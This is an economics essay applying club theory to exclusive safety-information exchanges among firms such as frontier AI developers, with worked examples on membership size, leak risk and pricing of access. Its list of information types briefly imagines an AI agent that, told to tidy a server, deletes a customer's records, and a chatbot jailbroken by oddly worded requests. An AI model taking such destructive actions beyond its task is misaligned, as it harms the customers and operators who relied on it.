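# Club Theory and Exclusive Exchanges of Safety Information among Firms

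## What a club good is, and why safety information might be one

Club theory is the branch of economics that studies goods a group can share while keeping outsiders out, such as a private swimming pool. It analyzes together how much of the good the group should provide and how many people should share it. Firms can share safety information in a similar way. A bank that has fought off an intruder, or an airline whose crew almost took off from the wrong runway, can pass on what it learned only to other banks or airlines. An arrangement like this, with rules on who belongs, is a safety information exchange. Several industries run one as an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body through which firms in one sector share security information. Frontier AI developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, have begun to do something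 similar.

If the information in such an exchange is a club good, club theory can help firms think about whom to admit and what to charge. Whether the information is a club good depends on two properties, rivalry and excludability.

### Rivalry, excludability and the four types of good

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less of it, or less value in it, for others. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities*, an introduction to the subject, gives the example of a sandwich: whoever eats it leaves nothing for anyone else. A lighthouse beam is not rival, because any number of ships can steer by it at once. Many goods, such as roads, lie in between. On an empty road, another driver doesn't affect the others. As traffic builds up, each new car slows the rest, and eventually the road is so full that one car can enter only when another leaves. Economists call this crowding or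 congestion, and the congestion cost is the loss that one more user causes to the existing ones.

Excludability is how easily an owner or group can keep a good from people who have not paid or been admitted. A pool's owner can keep others out with a gate and membership cards, but a lighthouse's owner has no practical way to stop passing ships from seeing it.

The two properties vary independently, and together they produce four types of good.

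| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a sandwich | Common-pool good: the nectar in an orchard |
| **Non-rival, at least until crowded** | Club good: a swimming pool | Pure public good: a lighthouse beam |

Neighbouring beekeepers share the orchard's limited nectar, so what one hive collects is lost to the others, yet the owner cannot realistically keep the bees out.

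Economists do not agree on all the labels. McNutt (1998), in *Public Goods & Club Goods*, prints two versions of the table, labelling the excludable, non-rival cell "local public good" in one and "club good" in the other. *The Ostroms and the Contestable Nature of Goods* (2022) argues that a change in technology or rules can move a good to another cell, so a public good can become a club good once someone devises a way to exclude people who do not pay. Television broadcasts changed in this way when broadcasters began scrambling them.

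### What safety exchanges carry

"Safety information" covers several things that behave differently once they leave the firm that holds them:

- **Incident:** a failure that did harm. An AI agent, told to tidy up a server, deletes a customer's records.
- **Near miss:** a failure that could have done harm and did not. The same agent issues the command to delete, and an engineer cancels it in time.
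- **Vulnerability:** a weakness that somebody could exploit. An oddly worded request gets a chatbot to answer questions it should refuse, which specialists call a jailbreak.
- **Threat indicator:** a trace that points to an attacker, such as the internet address from which someone keeps trying to steal a model's files.
- **Dangerous capability:** something a system can do that could cause harm on a large scale. A model under test writes working attack software without help.

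The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, runs an information exchange for several frontier AI developers. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information for this exchange, which are vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It does not list incidents or near misses. Sharing information between firms also differs from incident reporting, which the FMF describes as a one-way flow, typically from industry to an authority, within a set period after the event.

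### Why safety information looks like a club good, and where the fit fails

A developer that hears of a jailbreak from a competitor can test its own models for the same weakness, and the competitor can still use the information too. The competitor could also have kept quiet, or told only firms that had signed a confidentiality agreement. The warning is therefore non-rival and excludable, which makes it a club good, like a private swimming pool.

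Safety information fits the idea of a club good only loosely, though, partly because definitions differ. McNutt calls a public good a club good as soon as it becomes excludable, and Marciano's *James Buchanan* (2021), a history of the idea in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, likewise describes club goods as non-rival. On this usage, any warning that a firm can withhold is a club good. Specialists in club theory often apply a stricter test, under which the good must also become crowded, at least beyond some number of users. A pay-television programme fails that test because additional viewers don't make it worse for the others.

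The stricter test, which requires crowding, is more useful for deciding whom to admit, because crowding gives a club a reason to stop admitting people. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965), which founded the subject, showed that if newcomers take nothing from the members and would willingly bear some of the cost, a group of any finite size is too small. A closed exchange of purely non-rival warnings would be hard to justify on these terms.

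Something else would have to take the place of crowding, and the obvious candidate is leaks, because each additional member brings more staff, computers and contractors through which a secret can escape. The harm a leak does depends on the kind of information. An attacker who learns that firms have spotted his internet address will move to another one, and the old address becomes useless to everybody as a warning sign. Leaking a vulnerability is most dangerous before the members have repaired it. A leaked report of a near miss seldom helps an attacker, and the firm that reported it bears most of the damage, through bad publicity or lawsuits. The harm from leaking a dangerous capability is harder to judge, because others may learn what to attempt just from knowing that a model can do it.

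Competition may also have the same effect as crowding. If customers prefer the model that better resists misuse, a developer that shares its method loses part of its lead, even though it can still use the method. In that case the information is non-rival in use but rival in value. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a good deal between, say, a stolen password and a new training technique.

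A swimming club can exclude a member who stops paying, but an information exchange cannot take back what it has told a departing member, and any member can repeat what it has heard. The exchange has to rely on confidentiality agreements and members' fear of losing future information to keep what it has shared from spreading.

The members of an exchange also supply its contents themselves, from their own accidents and discoveries, whereas a swimming club buys its pool with members' dues. A member of an exchange can pay its dues and read everything while reporting nothing. A firm that the exchange turns away is also worse placed than a family that cannot get into the local pool. The family can join with others to build a second pool, and economists often complete Buchanan's model by assuming that the people left out form clubs of their own. But a second exchange would lack whatever the members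 of the first one know. The excluded firm's customers, who had no say in the membership rules, may suffer from an accident that a warning would have prevented.

### Where club theory came from

The modern theory of public goods starts with a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson, which was two and a half pages long (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). Samuelson described "collective consumption goods", which everyone can consume in full at the same time. He concluded that markets would supply too little of them, because each person gains by pretending to want the good less than he does and leaving others to pay. Richard Musgrave had made a similar argument in a 1939 footnote. If many people pay for a service, one of them can cut his contribution without noticeably affecting it, but if everyone does this, the service shrinks. Economists now call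 this free riding.

The standard classification of goods by excludability and rivalry is newer than club theory. For years Musgrave regarded the impossibility of exclusion as the defining feature of a public good, while Samuelson thought rivalry mattered more. In an unpublished 1959 note, Samuelson granted that one could post a toll collector on an uncrowded road, and asked whether one should. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the standard definition, which treats the two criteria separately, to a paper Musgrave presented in 1966 and published in 1969. The four-cell table first appeared in a 1973 textbook by Musgrave and his wife, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom filled the cells with examples in 1977.

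In 1956 Charles Tiebout found a partial way round Samuelson's problem. He pointed out that people can show what they want from local government by moving to the town whose services and taxes suit them, or "voting with their feet". McNutt notes that the argument requires, among other things, households that can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. Firms with only one information exchange available to them lack that choice. Boettke and Marciano (2017), in *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's*, reject the reading, often adopted by later writers, that Buchanan's clubs are a formal version of Tiebout's towns, arguing that Buchanan saw mobility as a cause of inefficiency.

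In 1965, the year of Buchanan's paper, Mancur Olson asked when a group welcomes newcomers. Firms that act together to keep a price high want as few sellers as possible, since every sale one of them makes is lost to the others. Olson called a group with such an aim exclusive. When the same firms lobby for a tax cut, they are an inclusive group and want all the support they can get, because another beneficiary does not reduce the others' benefit. Whether a group is exclusive or inclusive depends on its aim, not on the character of its members. Olson added that even an inclusive group will not welcome newcomers whose dues do not cover any loss they cause to the others.

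Rival firms that exchange safety information have mixed aims. Each may want every other firm warned, if an accident anywhere would bring public anger or strict laws on the whole industry. Each may also want to withhold anything that would help its competitors sell more. Olson thought organisations with mixed aims would be ambivalent about new entrants, and cited trade unions that preach working-class solidarity while using apprenticeship rules to limit entry to a trade.

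Buchanan set out to close the gap between the purely private good, best owned by one person or family, and Samuelson's purely public good, best shared by a group of unlimited size. He observed that European hotels had more shared bathrooms than American ones, and that rich families owned swimming pools while poorer communities organised shared ones. Each good has a best number of sharers, at which the saving from splitting the cost with one more person balances the added crowding. On his account, we can tell whether a good is private or public only after working out how many people should share it, so he did not classify goods beforehand. For the same reason, we do not need to classify safety information as private or public in advance.

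He also held that the theory applies only so far as people join for the good itself, not for company. A firm that joins an exchange mainly to look responsible is a similar case, and its behaviour may be a poor guide to what the information is worth to it.

Marciano, who worked through Buchanan's unpublished drafts and letters, finds a larger purpose behind the paper. Samuelson had left the division of costs to a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes by weighing one person's gain against another's. Buchanan objected that the weights come from the economist or planner who draws up the ranking, since nobody can know what something is worth to a person until that person faces the choice. Following the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, he wanted each user to pay what he was willing to pay, with everyone agreeing to the division. Clubs would make such individual prices possible, so members'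 shares could differ.

Buchanan expected this to work best in small groups, where people adapt to what the others do. In a large group, he thought, each person takes the others' conduct as given and benefits without contributing. Even a small group needed the power to exclude people who would not contribute. He believed the law could create that power almost anywhere, and named lighthouses and vaccines as goods that clubs could handle. On this view, whether contracts can make safety information excludable matters more than whether it is excludable by nature. But he judged an arrangement by whether the people inside it agreed to it, and an exchange can satisfy every member while leaving out a firm that needed the warning and could have received it without any loss to the others.

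### Four questions for the evidence

Applying club theory to an exchange of safety information raises four questions. The first is how many members the exchange should have. The size that gives each member the highest net benefit may be much smaller than the size that gives all firms together the highest total benefit. The second is how much is lost through exclusion, including both the benefit that excluded firms forgo and the expense of keeping them out. The third is how much members should give in return for access, whether in dues, fees for each use, or reports of their own. The fourth is whether such information can be priced at all, since one more reader costs nothing and a buyer cannot judge a secret before hearing it. If it can't be priced, the alternative is to ration it through rules on who gets the information, when, in how much detail, and for what use.

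## Theory: how many members an exchange should have

The best number of members for a club depends on how much the club has to share. Twenty families may overcrowd a small swimming pool but leave a large one half empty. The best size of pool depends in turn on how many families will pay for it, and Buchanan solved for membership and size together. The members of an information exchange must likewise decide how many firms to admit and how much to spend on staff, secure systems and legal advice.

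### Buchanan's two conditions

Essential Scholars (2023) describes the result as a best size of pool for any given membership and a best membership for any given pool.

Hindriks and Myles (2004), in *Intermediate Public Economics*, give a short algebraic version of club theory in which all members are alike. A facility of size x costs C(x) in total, and n members split the cost equally, so each pays C(x)/n and spends the rest of its budget on other things. A member is better off with more money left over and with a larger facility, and worse off with more members once the facility is crowded. The club chooses x and n to make each member as well off as possible.

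Start with a fixed membership and ask how large the facility should be. If one more unit of facility costs C′(x), each member pays C′(x)/n towards it. The club should expand as long as the extra unit is worth more than that to a member, and stop when

value of one more unit to each member = C′(x)/n

Multiplying both sides by n gives Samuelson's rule for public goods, that the values all members put on the last unit add up to its cost. The rule also applies to a club because every member uses the whole facility, as everyone uses the whole of a public good.

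Next, fix the facility and ask how many members should share it. When a club of n members admits one more, each existing member's dues fall from C/n to C/(n+1). The saving is C/[n(n+1)], which is close to C/n² unless the club is very small. The newcomer also takes up room. If k is the money value of what each existing member loses by this, the club should go on admitting people while the saving exceeds k, and stop when

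k = C/n²

Suppose families split equally the $12,000 yearly cost of a pool. An eleventh family saves each of the first ten about $109 a year, but a twenty-first saves each of the first twenty only about $29. Each new family saves the others less and makes the pool more crowded, so at some point the added crowding outweighs the savings.

Multiplying this condition by n gives nk = C/n. The left side is the total loss a newcomer causes to all the members, and the right side is each member's dues. So at the best size, equal dues make each member pay exactly for the crowding it causes. Takekuma, in *Pareto Optimum Allocations in the Economy with Clubs*, derives the same equality for a club whose members have different tastes, if a set of prices supports the arrangement.

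The club has to satisfy both conditions together because x and n affect both. *Clubland Revisited*, a Louvain working paper that re-examined Buchanan's argument, compares the problem to a hill with two ridges. One ridge joins the best memberships for each facility, and the other joins the best facilities for each membership. If the hill has a summit, both ridges lead there.

Members also come in whole numbers. Buchanan noted that one person may be too few to share a good and two too many, in which case only partial sharing would satisfy the condition exactly. This hardly matters in a swimming club of 300 families, but in an exchange of six firms, adding or removing one can matter a lot.

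### Why a limit on size needs crowding

If a newcomer takes nothing from the members, k is zero and the condition becomes 0 = C/n², which no finite n satisfies. The saving from one more member shrinks as the group grows but never reaches zero, which is why Buchanan found every finite group too small for such a good.

Crowding is necessary for a club to have a best size, but *Clubland Revisited* shows that it isn't always sufficient. A four-lane road carries twice the traffic of a two-lane road at the same speed. Water mains, sewers and power grids work the same way because a customer cares only whether the system is large enough for the number of people using it. If doubling such a system also doubles its cost, a network for 2,000 households is as good for each of them as a network for 1,000. There is a best ratio of capacity to users, but every size with that ratio is equally good. If people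 also value a larger facility for its own sake, as swimmers might, doubling both the pool and the membership makes everyone better off, and the club should grow without limit unless costs per unit start to rise steeply.

A finite best size is much more likely when a larger membership in itself makes members worse off, even if the facility grows too. The paper gives the example of students who feel lost in a large university despite its better library. It describes such losses as typical of true clubs but much less typical of public services, and concludes that for a wide class of goods there is no reason to exclude anyone voluntarily.

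We can test any claim that an exchange of safety information is full by imagining it with twice as many members and twice the budget. If that would solve the problem, the exchange needs more money rather than a limit on membership.

### What can be crowded when the good is information

The most obvious candidate for crowding in an exchange is readers' time. Every report takes time to read, and a serious warning is easier to miss among fifty trivial ones. Crowding depends on the number of reports, so the number of firms matters only indirectly. Four firms that each send ten reports a week take up as much of a reader's time as forty firms that each send one. *Tiebout jurisdictions and clubs* (Sandler, 2023) describes a similar version of club theory, published by Eitan Berglas in 1976, in which crowding depends on the number of members multiplied by the visits each one makes. Hindriks and Myles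 add that members who pay a fixed fee visit too often, because none of them counts the delay that a visit causes to the others. Flat dues cause the same problem in an exchange, because a firm that spends a few minutes writing a trivial report doesn't count the few minutes that every other member spends reading it.

But noise is a weak reason to limit membership under the test, because an exchange with twice the members and twice the budget could hire twice as many analysts to merge duplicates, discard trivia and put urgent warnings at the top. Duplicates are also somewhat useful, since five reports of the same attack show that it is widespread. Noise alone would justify spending more on analysts and possibly limiting the number of reports.

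Leaks are harder to prevent by spending more. If each member has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five members and 33 per cent with twenty. Access controls can reduce each member's chance, but for any given level of security the overall risk still rises with every firm that joins.

Candour is probably the hardest to restore with money. People decide how much to put in a report knowing who will read it. An engineer might describe her team's mistake in detail to four people at other firms whom she has worked with for years, but send forty strangers a summary that a lawyer has checked. As an exchange grows, its members may therefore receive more reports but learn less from each. Removing the names of reporting firms would help somewhat, although in a small industry readers can often guess them. Splitting a large exchange into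 small working groups would help too, but each group would be a small club.

Decisions also become harder as an exchange grows. *Clubland Revisited* points out that, even without any other crowding, a typical member has less influence in a larger club. Members of an exchange have to agree on what counts as confidential, whether governments may see reports and who else may join. A firm's share of the votes falls from a fifth in a group of five to a fortieth in a group of forty, and if the rules require unanimity, any one of the forty can block a change. If every pair of members signs its own confidentiality agreement, five firms need 10 agreements, nine need 36 and seventeen need 136. A central body with one standard contract removes most of this paperwork, but members give up some control to its staff.

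Economists have modelled the loss from a competitor's knowing separately, as part of how rival firms compete, and the example below leaves it out.

Despite these losses, an exchange gains something from new members that a swimming club doesn't, because each one may have seen a hazard that nobody else has. In this respect an exchange is more like a telephone network, which *Clubland Revisited* uses as its example of a service that gets better as more people join, provided the system doesn't become overloaded.

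### A worked example

The following example puts a gain from numbers and a loss from numbers in one formula. The figures are illustrative inventions and describe no real exchange. Let W(n) be the net benefit to each member of an exchange with n members:

W(n) = V[1 − (1 − p)^n] − F/n − L[1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)]

- V = 100 is the value to a member of a warning about a hazard.
- p = 0.2 is the chance that any one member has seen the hazard.
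- F = 30 is the running cost of the exchange, which the members share equally.
- L = 200 is each member's loss if another member leaks what they have shared.
- q = 0.02 is the chance that any one other member leaks.

The first term is the value of a warning multiplied by the chance that at least one member can give it. That chance is 20 per cent with one member, 36 per cent with two and 87 per cent with nine. Each new member adds less than the one before, since the others have probably seen the hazard already. The second term is the member's share of the running cost. The last is the loss from a leak multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other n − 1 members leaks.

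| Members | Warning | Share of cost | Expected leak loss | Benefit per member, W(n) | Total benefit, nW(n) | W(n) if q = 0.05 | W(n) if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| 2 | 36.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 6.0 | 15.5 | 45.7 | 228.5 | **24.1** | 61.2 |
| 8 | 83.2 | 3.8 | 26.4 | 53.1 | 424.8 | 19.1 | 79.5 |
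| 9 | 86.6 | 3.3 | 29.8 | **53.4** | 480.6 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 3.0 | 33.3 | 53.0 | 530.1 | 12.3 | 86.3 |
| 12 | 93.1 | 2.5 | 39.9 | 50.8 | 609.3 | 4.4 | 90.6 |
| 17 | 97.7 | 1.8 | 55.2 | 40.7 | **692.6** | −16.0 | 96.0 |
| 18 | 98.2 | 1.7 | 58.1 | 38.4 | 691.1 | −19.8 | 96.5 |

A single firm would lose money by running the system alone, like Buchanan's swimmer, who values a pool at less than its full price and so can have one only by sharing it. As more firms join, the net benefit per member rises until there are nine. The ninth firm brings each of the others 3.4 in better warnings and 0.4 in lower dues but adds 3.5 in leak risk, so they gain slightly. A tenth would bring each of them 2.7 in better warnings and 0.3 in lower dues but add 3.4 in leak risk, so they would lose slightly.

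The best size depends heavily on how likely members are to leak. If each member's chance of leaking rises from 2 to 5 per cent, the best size falls from nine to five, and an exchange of fourteen or more firms is worse than none. If nobody leaks, there is no best size, and benefit per member rises towards 100 as the exchange grows. At a 2 per cent chance of leaking, any size from seven to eleven members gives a benefit per member within 1.5 of the maximum, so a real exchange would gain little from calculating its ideal size precisely.

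Loss of candour can limit the size of an exchange even without leaks. Suppose q is zero and, with every member after the second, all the firms withhold another 5 per cent of what they would otherwise have told one another. Benefit per member then peaks at 12 members.

The example has so far kept the facility fixed, so it has used only half of Buchanan's argument. Suppose the exchange can spend 90 instead of 30 and thereby halve each member's chance of leaking to 1 per cent. The extra security is worth its cost only if there are at least seven members. An exchange of nine would therefore choose the better system, but the best size would then rise to 13, where each member gets 64.9 instead of 53.4. An exchange that chose its ideal size first and its security budget afterwards would have too few members.

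The example also treats all firms as alike. Sandler describes clubs that care who joins, such as a learned society that gives distinguished scholars free membership because they attract other members. In the original example, the nine members would gain from admitting a tenth firm if its chance of having seen the hazard were above about 23 per cent. A firm with a 50 per cent chance would make each of them 3.6 better off, and a firm with a 5 per cent chance would make each of them 2.4 worse off. The firm with the 5 per cent chance might be a new one with a tiny safety team, which would have the most to learn from the exchange.

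Differences between firms also affect what they want from an exchange after joining. *Clubland Revisited* contrasts a keen golfer who wants an empty course with a member who plays on doctor's orders and wants company at the bar, and notes that no single ratio of members to facilities suits both. Similarly, a developer with fifty security staff may want every raw report, while one with two may want a one-page weekly summary.

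### Benefit per member or benefit in total

In the example, benefit per member peaks at nine firms, but total benefit peaks at 17. Economists disagreed about which size a club should aim for. Buchanan asked what size was best for a representative member. In 1973 Yew-Kwang Ng objected that this was the wrong starting point. Takekuma, who works through Ng's argument as a formal theorem, says that Buchanan gave the conditions for an individual's best choice but presented them as the conditions for Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off.

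Ng worked directly from that definition, comparing the value each person places on membership with the total loss to existing members when one more person joins. At an optimum, everyone in the club values membership at least as much as this loss, and nobody outside values it more. Otherwise people could bargain to their mutual benefit. For example, an outsider who values entry at more than the members' combined loss could compensate them all and still be better off.

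An exchange of nine fails Ng's test if the firms outside have no other exchange to join. Admitting a tenth firm costs the existing members 0.4 each, or 3.5 altogether, while the newcomer gains 53.0. It could pay every member 1 on top of its normal dues and still be 44 better off. Such bargains are possible up to and including the seventeenth firm, which gains 40.7 and costs the others 36.5, but not for the eighteenth, which would gain 38.4 and cost the others 39.9.

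The figure of 17 assumes that a firm outside the exchange gets nothing. But such a firm still has a 20 per cent chance of spotting the hazard by itself, which is worth 20. If we count that, the best size for all firms together falls from 17 to 14, while the best size for members is still nine. Either way, members who run the exchange for their own benefit stop admitting firms too early.

Members of an exchange stop admitting firms too early because they share costs equally. A tenth firm that pays only a tenth of the running cost makes the other nine slightly worse off, so they refuse it, even though it would be willing to pay more. If the exchange could charge newcomers for the full loss they cause, members would have no reason to turn firms away until the exchange reached the size that is best for all firms combined.

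Others then worked out when the two answers agree. Takekuma credits Berglas (1976) with a condition for the social optimum, and Elhanan Helpman and Arye Hillman (1977) with correctly distinguishing Buchanan's problem from Ng's. Whether the answers agree depends on how many clubs there can be. When people whom one club turns away can start another just as good, the size that is best for each member is also best for everyone together, and Buchanan is right. For example, if 18 firms form two exchanges of nine, their total benefit is 961, but if they have only one exchange, the most it can produce is 693. Ng is right when there is room for only one club, as in Takekuma's model. An industry could have room for only one exchange because a second would be too expensive, because the first has information nobody else can supply, or because there are too few firms.

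Ng's test largely avoids Buchanan's objection to weighing one person's gain against another's loss, because it relies on what a newcomer would pay and what members would accept as compensation. Adding up benefits is also less of a problem for firms than for people, because firms' gains and losses are mostly financial. But neither the per-member figure nor the total includes the customers and bystanders whom a warning might protect. Counting them would usually favour a larger exchange, unless the information would endanger the public if it leaked.

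Fraser and Hollander (1990), in *On Membership in Clubs*, criticise models in which a planner picks the number of members, because clubs are voluntary. If the last person the planner admits is worse off inside, somebody must have forced him to join. If he is strictly better off, similar people outside would also like to join, and the models do not explain what keeps them out. An exchange that stops at nine members is in the second situation. Its ninth member gains a great deal and a tenth would gain nearly as much, so the exchange needs a rule for refusing applicants.

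In Fraser and Hollander's model, households with different incomes choose whether to join a club. Under fairly general conditions, the households that join are all those above some income. A higher charge per visit can also increase membership, because existing members visit less often and the less crowded club attracts outsiders. By the same logic, more firms might want to join an exchange that discouraged trivial reports.

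Berliant and Edwards (2004), in *Efficient allocations in club economies*, argue that the classical conditions are incorrect because they apparently leave out a term for compensating people who move from one group to another.

### The firms left over

Two exchanges of nine need 18 firms. In an industry of 12, one exchange of nine leaves three firms outside. Those three can form their own exchange, but the chance that at least one member knows about a given hazard is only about 49 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in the larger exchange.

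| How 12 firms divide | Benefit per firm | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange of 12 | 50.8 | 609 |
| Two exchanges of 6 | 49.6 | 595 |
| One exchange of 9 and one of 3 | 53.4 for the nine, 30.9 for the three | 573 |

The total benefit to the 12 firms is highest when they all share one exchange. But nine of them can gain 2.6 each by shutting out the other three, who lose 19.9 each. The three could respond by offering six of the nine slightly more than 53.4 each to join them in a new exchange of nine. That would leave a different three outside, who could then do the same. Any division of the 12 firms leaves some group that would do better by breaking away, so economists say that the core, the set of arrangements that no group wants to leave, is empty. Sandler calls this the integer problem, because it arises when the population doesn't divide evenly into clubs of the best size. Real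 firms cannot switch exchanges this easily, because they have signed contracts and built trust with particular people. It is more likely that whichever nine organise first will stay together and the others will remain outside.

Hindriks and Myles examine the same case, in which the population is larger than one club of the best size but smaller than two. They compare it to an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, because a small group can raise its own benefit at the expense of everyone else. The problem shrinks as the population grows. In the example, twelve firms cannot be divided into exchanges of nine or ten, but 120 firms could form ten exchanges of nine and three of ten, and the average firm would get 53.3, almost the maximum.

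Two exchanges can be better than one, even in a small industry. With 13 firms, an exchange of seven and one of six have a higher total than a single exchange of 13, by 661 to 639, because a leak in one doesn't harm the other. But each exchange misses hazards that only the other has seen. If they share warnings with each other to make up for this, they bring back much of the leak risk that separating had avoided.

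If an exchange must exclude some firms, it needs a way to choose its members. *Participation rules for Pareto-optimal clubs*, a study of clubs with more applicants than places, finds that selling lottery tickets for membership is better for society than selling vouchers that guarantee it. A lottery makes sense for a golf course, where members are much alike, but little sense for an exchange of warnings, because the firm that loses the draw may be the one that has seen the hazard.

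The problem of leftover firms doesn't arise if the best size for members is at least as large as the industry. If the exchange in the example spends 90 on security instead of 30, its best size is 13. Each member would then get 61.1 in an exchange of nine and 64.7 in an exchange of twelve, so nine members would want the other three firms to join.

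## Theory: whether non-rival information can be priced or rationed

An exchange can limit its membership by setting an access price, meaning whatever a firm gives up to join or use the exchange, and letting each firm decide whether membership is worth it. Or it can ration the information by rule. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone should charge for a non-rival good.

### The case against charging, and the reply

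In 1958, Samuelson used television to argue against charging for non-rival goods. A broadcaster that scrambles its signal can exclude people who do not pay, but one more viewer still costs it nothing. A price is efficient when it equals the cost of serving one more buyer, which here is zero. Any higher price turns away people who could have watched at no extra cost. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* traces this argument through Samuelson's later writings. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak warning in a shared database. If a firm would gain 20 from reading the warning, a fee of 25 would deter it, and that gain would be lost without any saving in cost.

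In 1964 the economist Jora Minasian read Samuelson as concluding that television should be free. Samuelson had not said this, and he replied that he had expressed no opinion on subscription television. Minasian objected that Samuelson's argument assumes the programmes have already been made. Someone has to decide which ones to make, and charging for them shows which ones viewers value.

Demsetz (1964), in *The Exchange and Enforcement of Property Rights*, made a similar point about a bridge. One more crossing may cost nothing, but the bridge will wear out with age, and someone will have to decide whether to replace it or build another closer to some of its users. Tolls give the owner evidence of what a crossing is worth, which the owner would otherwise have to guess. They also raise money that would otherwise have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a tax that discourages some other useful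 activity. Excluding people who do not pay also removes the temptation to free ride.

Demsetz argued that charging for a good makes sense only if what the owner learns from charging is worth more than the cost of collecting the money and keeping out people who do not pay. A shopping plaza may do better to let everyone park free than to pay for gates and attendants, even if some drivers never enter a shop. The shoppers pay for the parking through the price of the goods. Beekeepers take nectar from apple orchards free of charge, and this is efficient if bargaining over it would cost more than it would gain.

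His argument gives less support to charging for safety information that would exist anyway. A developer learns about its own accidents whether or not anyone pays, and it tests its models mainly for its own benefit. Payment is still needed for the work of sharing, such as an engineer's time to write a report, a lawyer's time to check it and the salaries of the exchange's staff. The argument is much stronger for a specialist company that searches for weaknesses in other firms' models, because it would stop searching if nobody paid.

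### Three firms and a bill of 90

Suppose an exchange costs 90 a year to run. Access is worth 100 a year to firm A, 60 to firm B and 20 to firm C, and for simplicity these values do not depend on who else joins. Together the firms value access at 180, so the exchange is worth running. Giving C access adds nothing to the cost, so all three should have it.

If they split the cost equally, each owes 30, and C leaves because access is worth only 20 to it. A and B then pay 45 each, which both are willing to do. The exchange survives, but its net benefit falls from 90 to 70 because C loses access worth 20. No single price can both keep C and cover the cost, since C would pay at most 20 and three payments of 20 leave the exchange 30 short.

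Equal shares can also end an exchange. If access were worth 80 to A and 40 to B, the three firms would together value it at 140, still well above its cost of 90. But C would leave when asked for 30, B would leave when asked for 45, and A would not pay 90 alone. Clemson Economics' *The Optimal Supply of Public Goods* (2000), a set of lecture notes, concludes that a private market charging everyone a single price for such a good produces none of it. This does not always happen. In the original figures, A and B value access highly enough to cover the cost between them.

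With the original values, charges of 50, 30 and 10 would cover the cost and keep all three firms. Demsetz (1970), in *The Private Production of Public Goods*, argued that competing sellers could arrive at such different prices. The Clemson notes explain his comparison with cattle. A steer yields both meat and a hide, which are sold to different buyers at different prices, and farmers raise another steer as long as the two payments together cover its cost. Similarly, a charge for shared information is efficient if it keeps nobody out. Charges of 60, 20 and 10 would be just as efficient, so the choice between the two sets is a matter of bargaining or fairness.

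Marciano explains that Buchanan had a further reason to want to charge members different prices. Buyers of bread all face one price and adjust by buying more or less. Members of a club all get the same shared good and cannot adjust the quantity, so the price has to differ from person to person instead.

### Why firms understate what access is worth

To set charges of 50, 30 and 10, the exchange has to know what access is worth to each firm, but a firm that expects its charge to depend on the value it states has a reason to understate it. Suppose charges are proportional to stated values and A says 60 instead of 100. Its charge falls from 50 to about 39, while B's rises from 30 to about 39 and C's from 10 to about 13. If every firm claimed slightly less than half its true value, the claims would add up to less than 90 and the exchange would never open.

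Samuelson attacked this weakness in 1967. Hammond reports that he called a seller who charges each customer exactly what the good is worth to that customer "just another name for God", and thought that guessing this value correctly would take a miracle even with two customers. Buchanan was more optimistic about small groups. In the example, a firm that greatly understates what the exchange is worth to it risks losing the exchange, so it has a reason to hold back. But it may also expect the others to make up the difference, and the firms are most likely to leave A to pay, since A has the most to lose.

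Clarke (1971) proposed a rule that removes the reason to understate demand. Each participant pays the cost minus the others' stated demand. Clarke wrote the rule for choosing how much of a good to supply, but a simple version, with no charge below zero, works for deciding whether to open the exchange. B and C together value access at 80, so A pays the remaining 10 of the 90 cost. B pays nothing because A and C together value access at 120, which exceeds the cost, and C pays nothing for the same reason. A's stated demand can affect whether the exchange opens but not what A pays if it does, so A gains nothing by understating it. However, the rule collects only 10 towards the cost, so somebody else has to pay the other 80.

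| Way of charging | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total collected | Value of access used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| One price that C will accept | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| Equal shares among firms that stay | 45 | 45 | out | 90 | 160 |
| Charges based on true values | 50 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Clarke's rule | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 180 |

In practice, an exchange can base dues on something it can check, such as the revenue in company accounts. Firms rarely understate revenue just to save on dues, and a larger firm usually has more to protect. If the revenues of A, B and C were in the ratio 5:3:1, dues in proportion to revenue would be 50, 30 and 10. But revenue is only a rough guide to what a warning is worth. C might be a large company for which AI is a sideline. If it earned as much as B, its dues would be about 25, and it would leave. The exchange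 could give C a discount, but then every firm would have a reason to say that it needs one.

### What later theory concludes

Economists also use the term "excludable public good" for a club good that does not become crowded. In 1974 William Oakland argued that even perfectly competitive sellers would produce too little of such a good. In 1980 he and Dagobert Brito studied a single seller who does not know what each buyer would pay, and assumed that the seller posts a price. Schmitz (1997), in *Monopolistic Provision of Excludable Public Goods under Private Information*, removed that assumption and let the seller offer any contract.

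Schmitz's buyers tell the truth about their values only if doing so leaves them with some gain, and that gain comes out of the seller's revenue. The seller therefore treats a buyer who values the good at v as if the value were only

v − [1 − F(v)]/f(v)

Here F(v) is the probability that a buyer's value is below v, and f(v) is the density of buyers' values at v. A profit-maximizing seller serves a buyer only if this reduced value covers the cost of serving that buyer. It produces the good only if the reduced values of all the buyers it serves, minus those costs, add up to at least the fixed cost.

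Suppose an exchange has many potential members, whose values for access are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A firm's reduced value is v − (100 − v), or 2v − 100, which is negative if the firm values access at less than 50. A profit-seeking seller would charge 50 and turn away half the firms, even if serving them cost nothing. Excluding them would lose an average of 12.5 in value per potential member.

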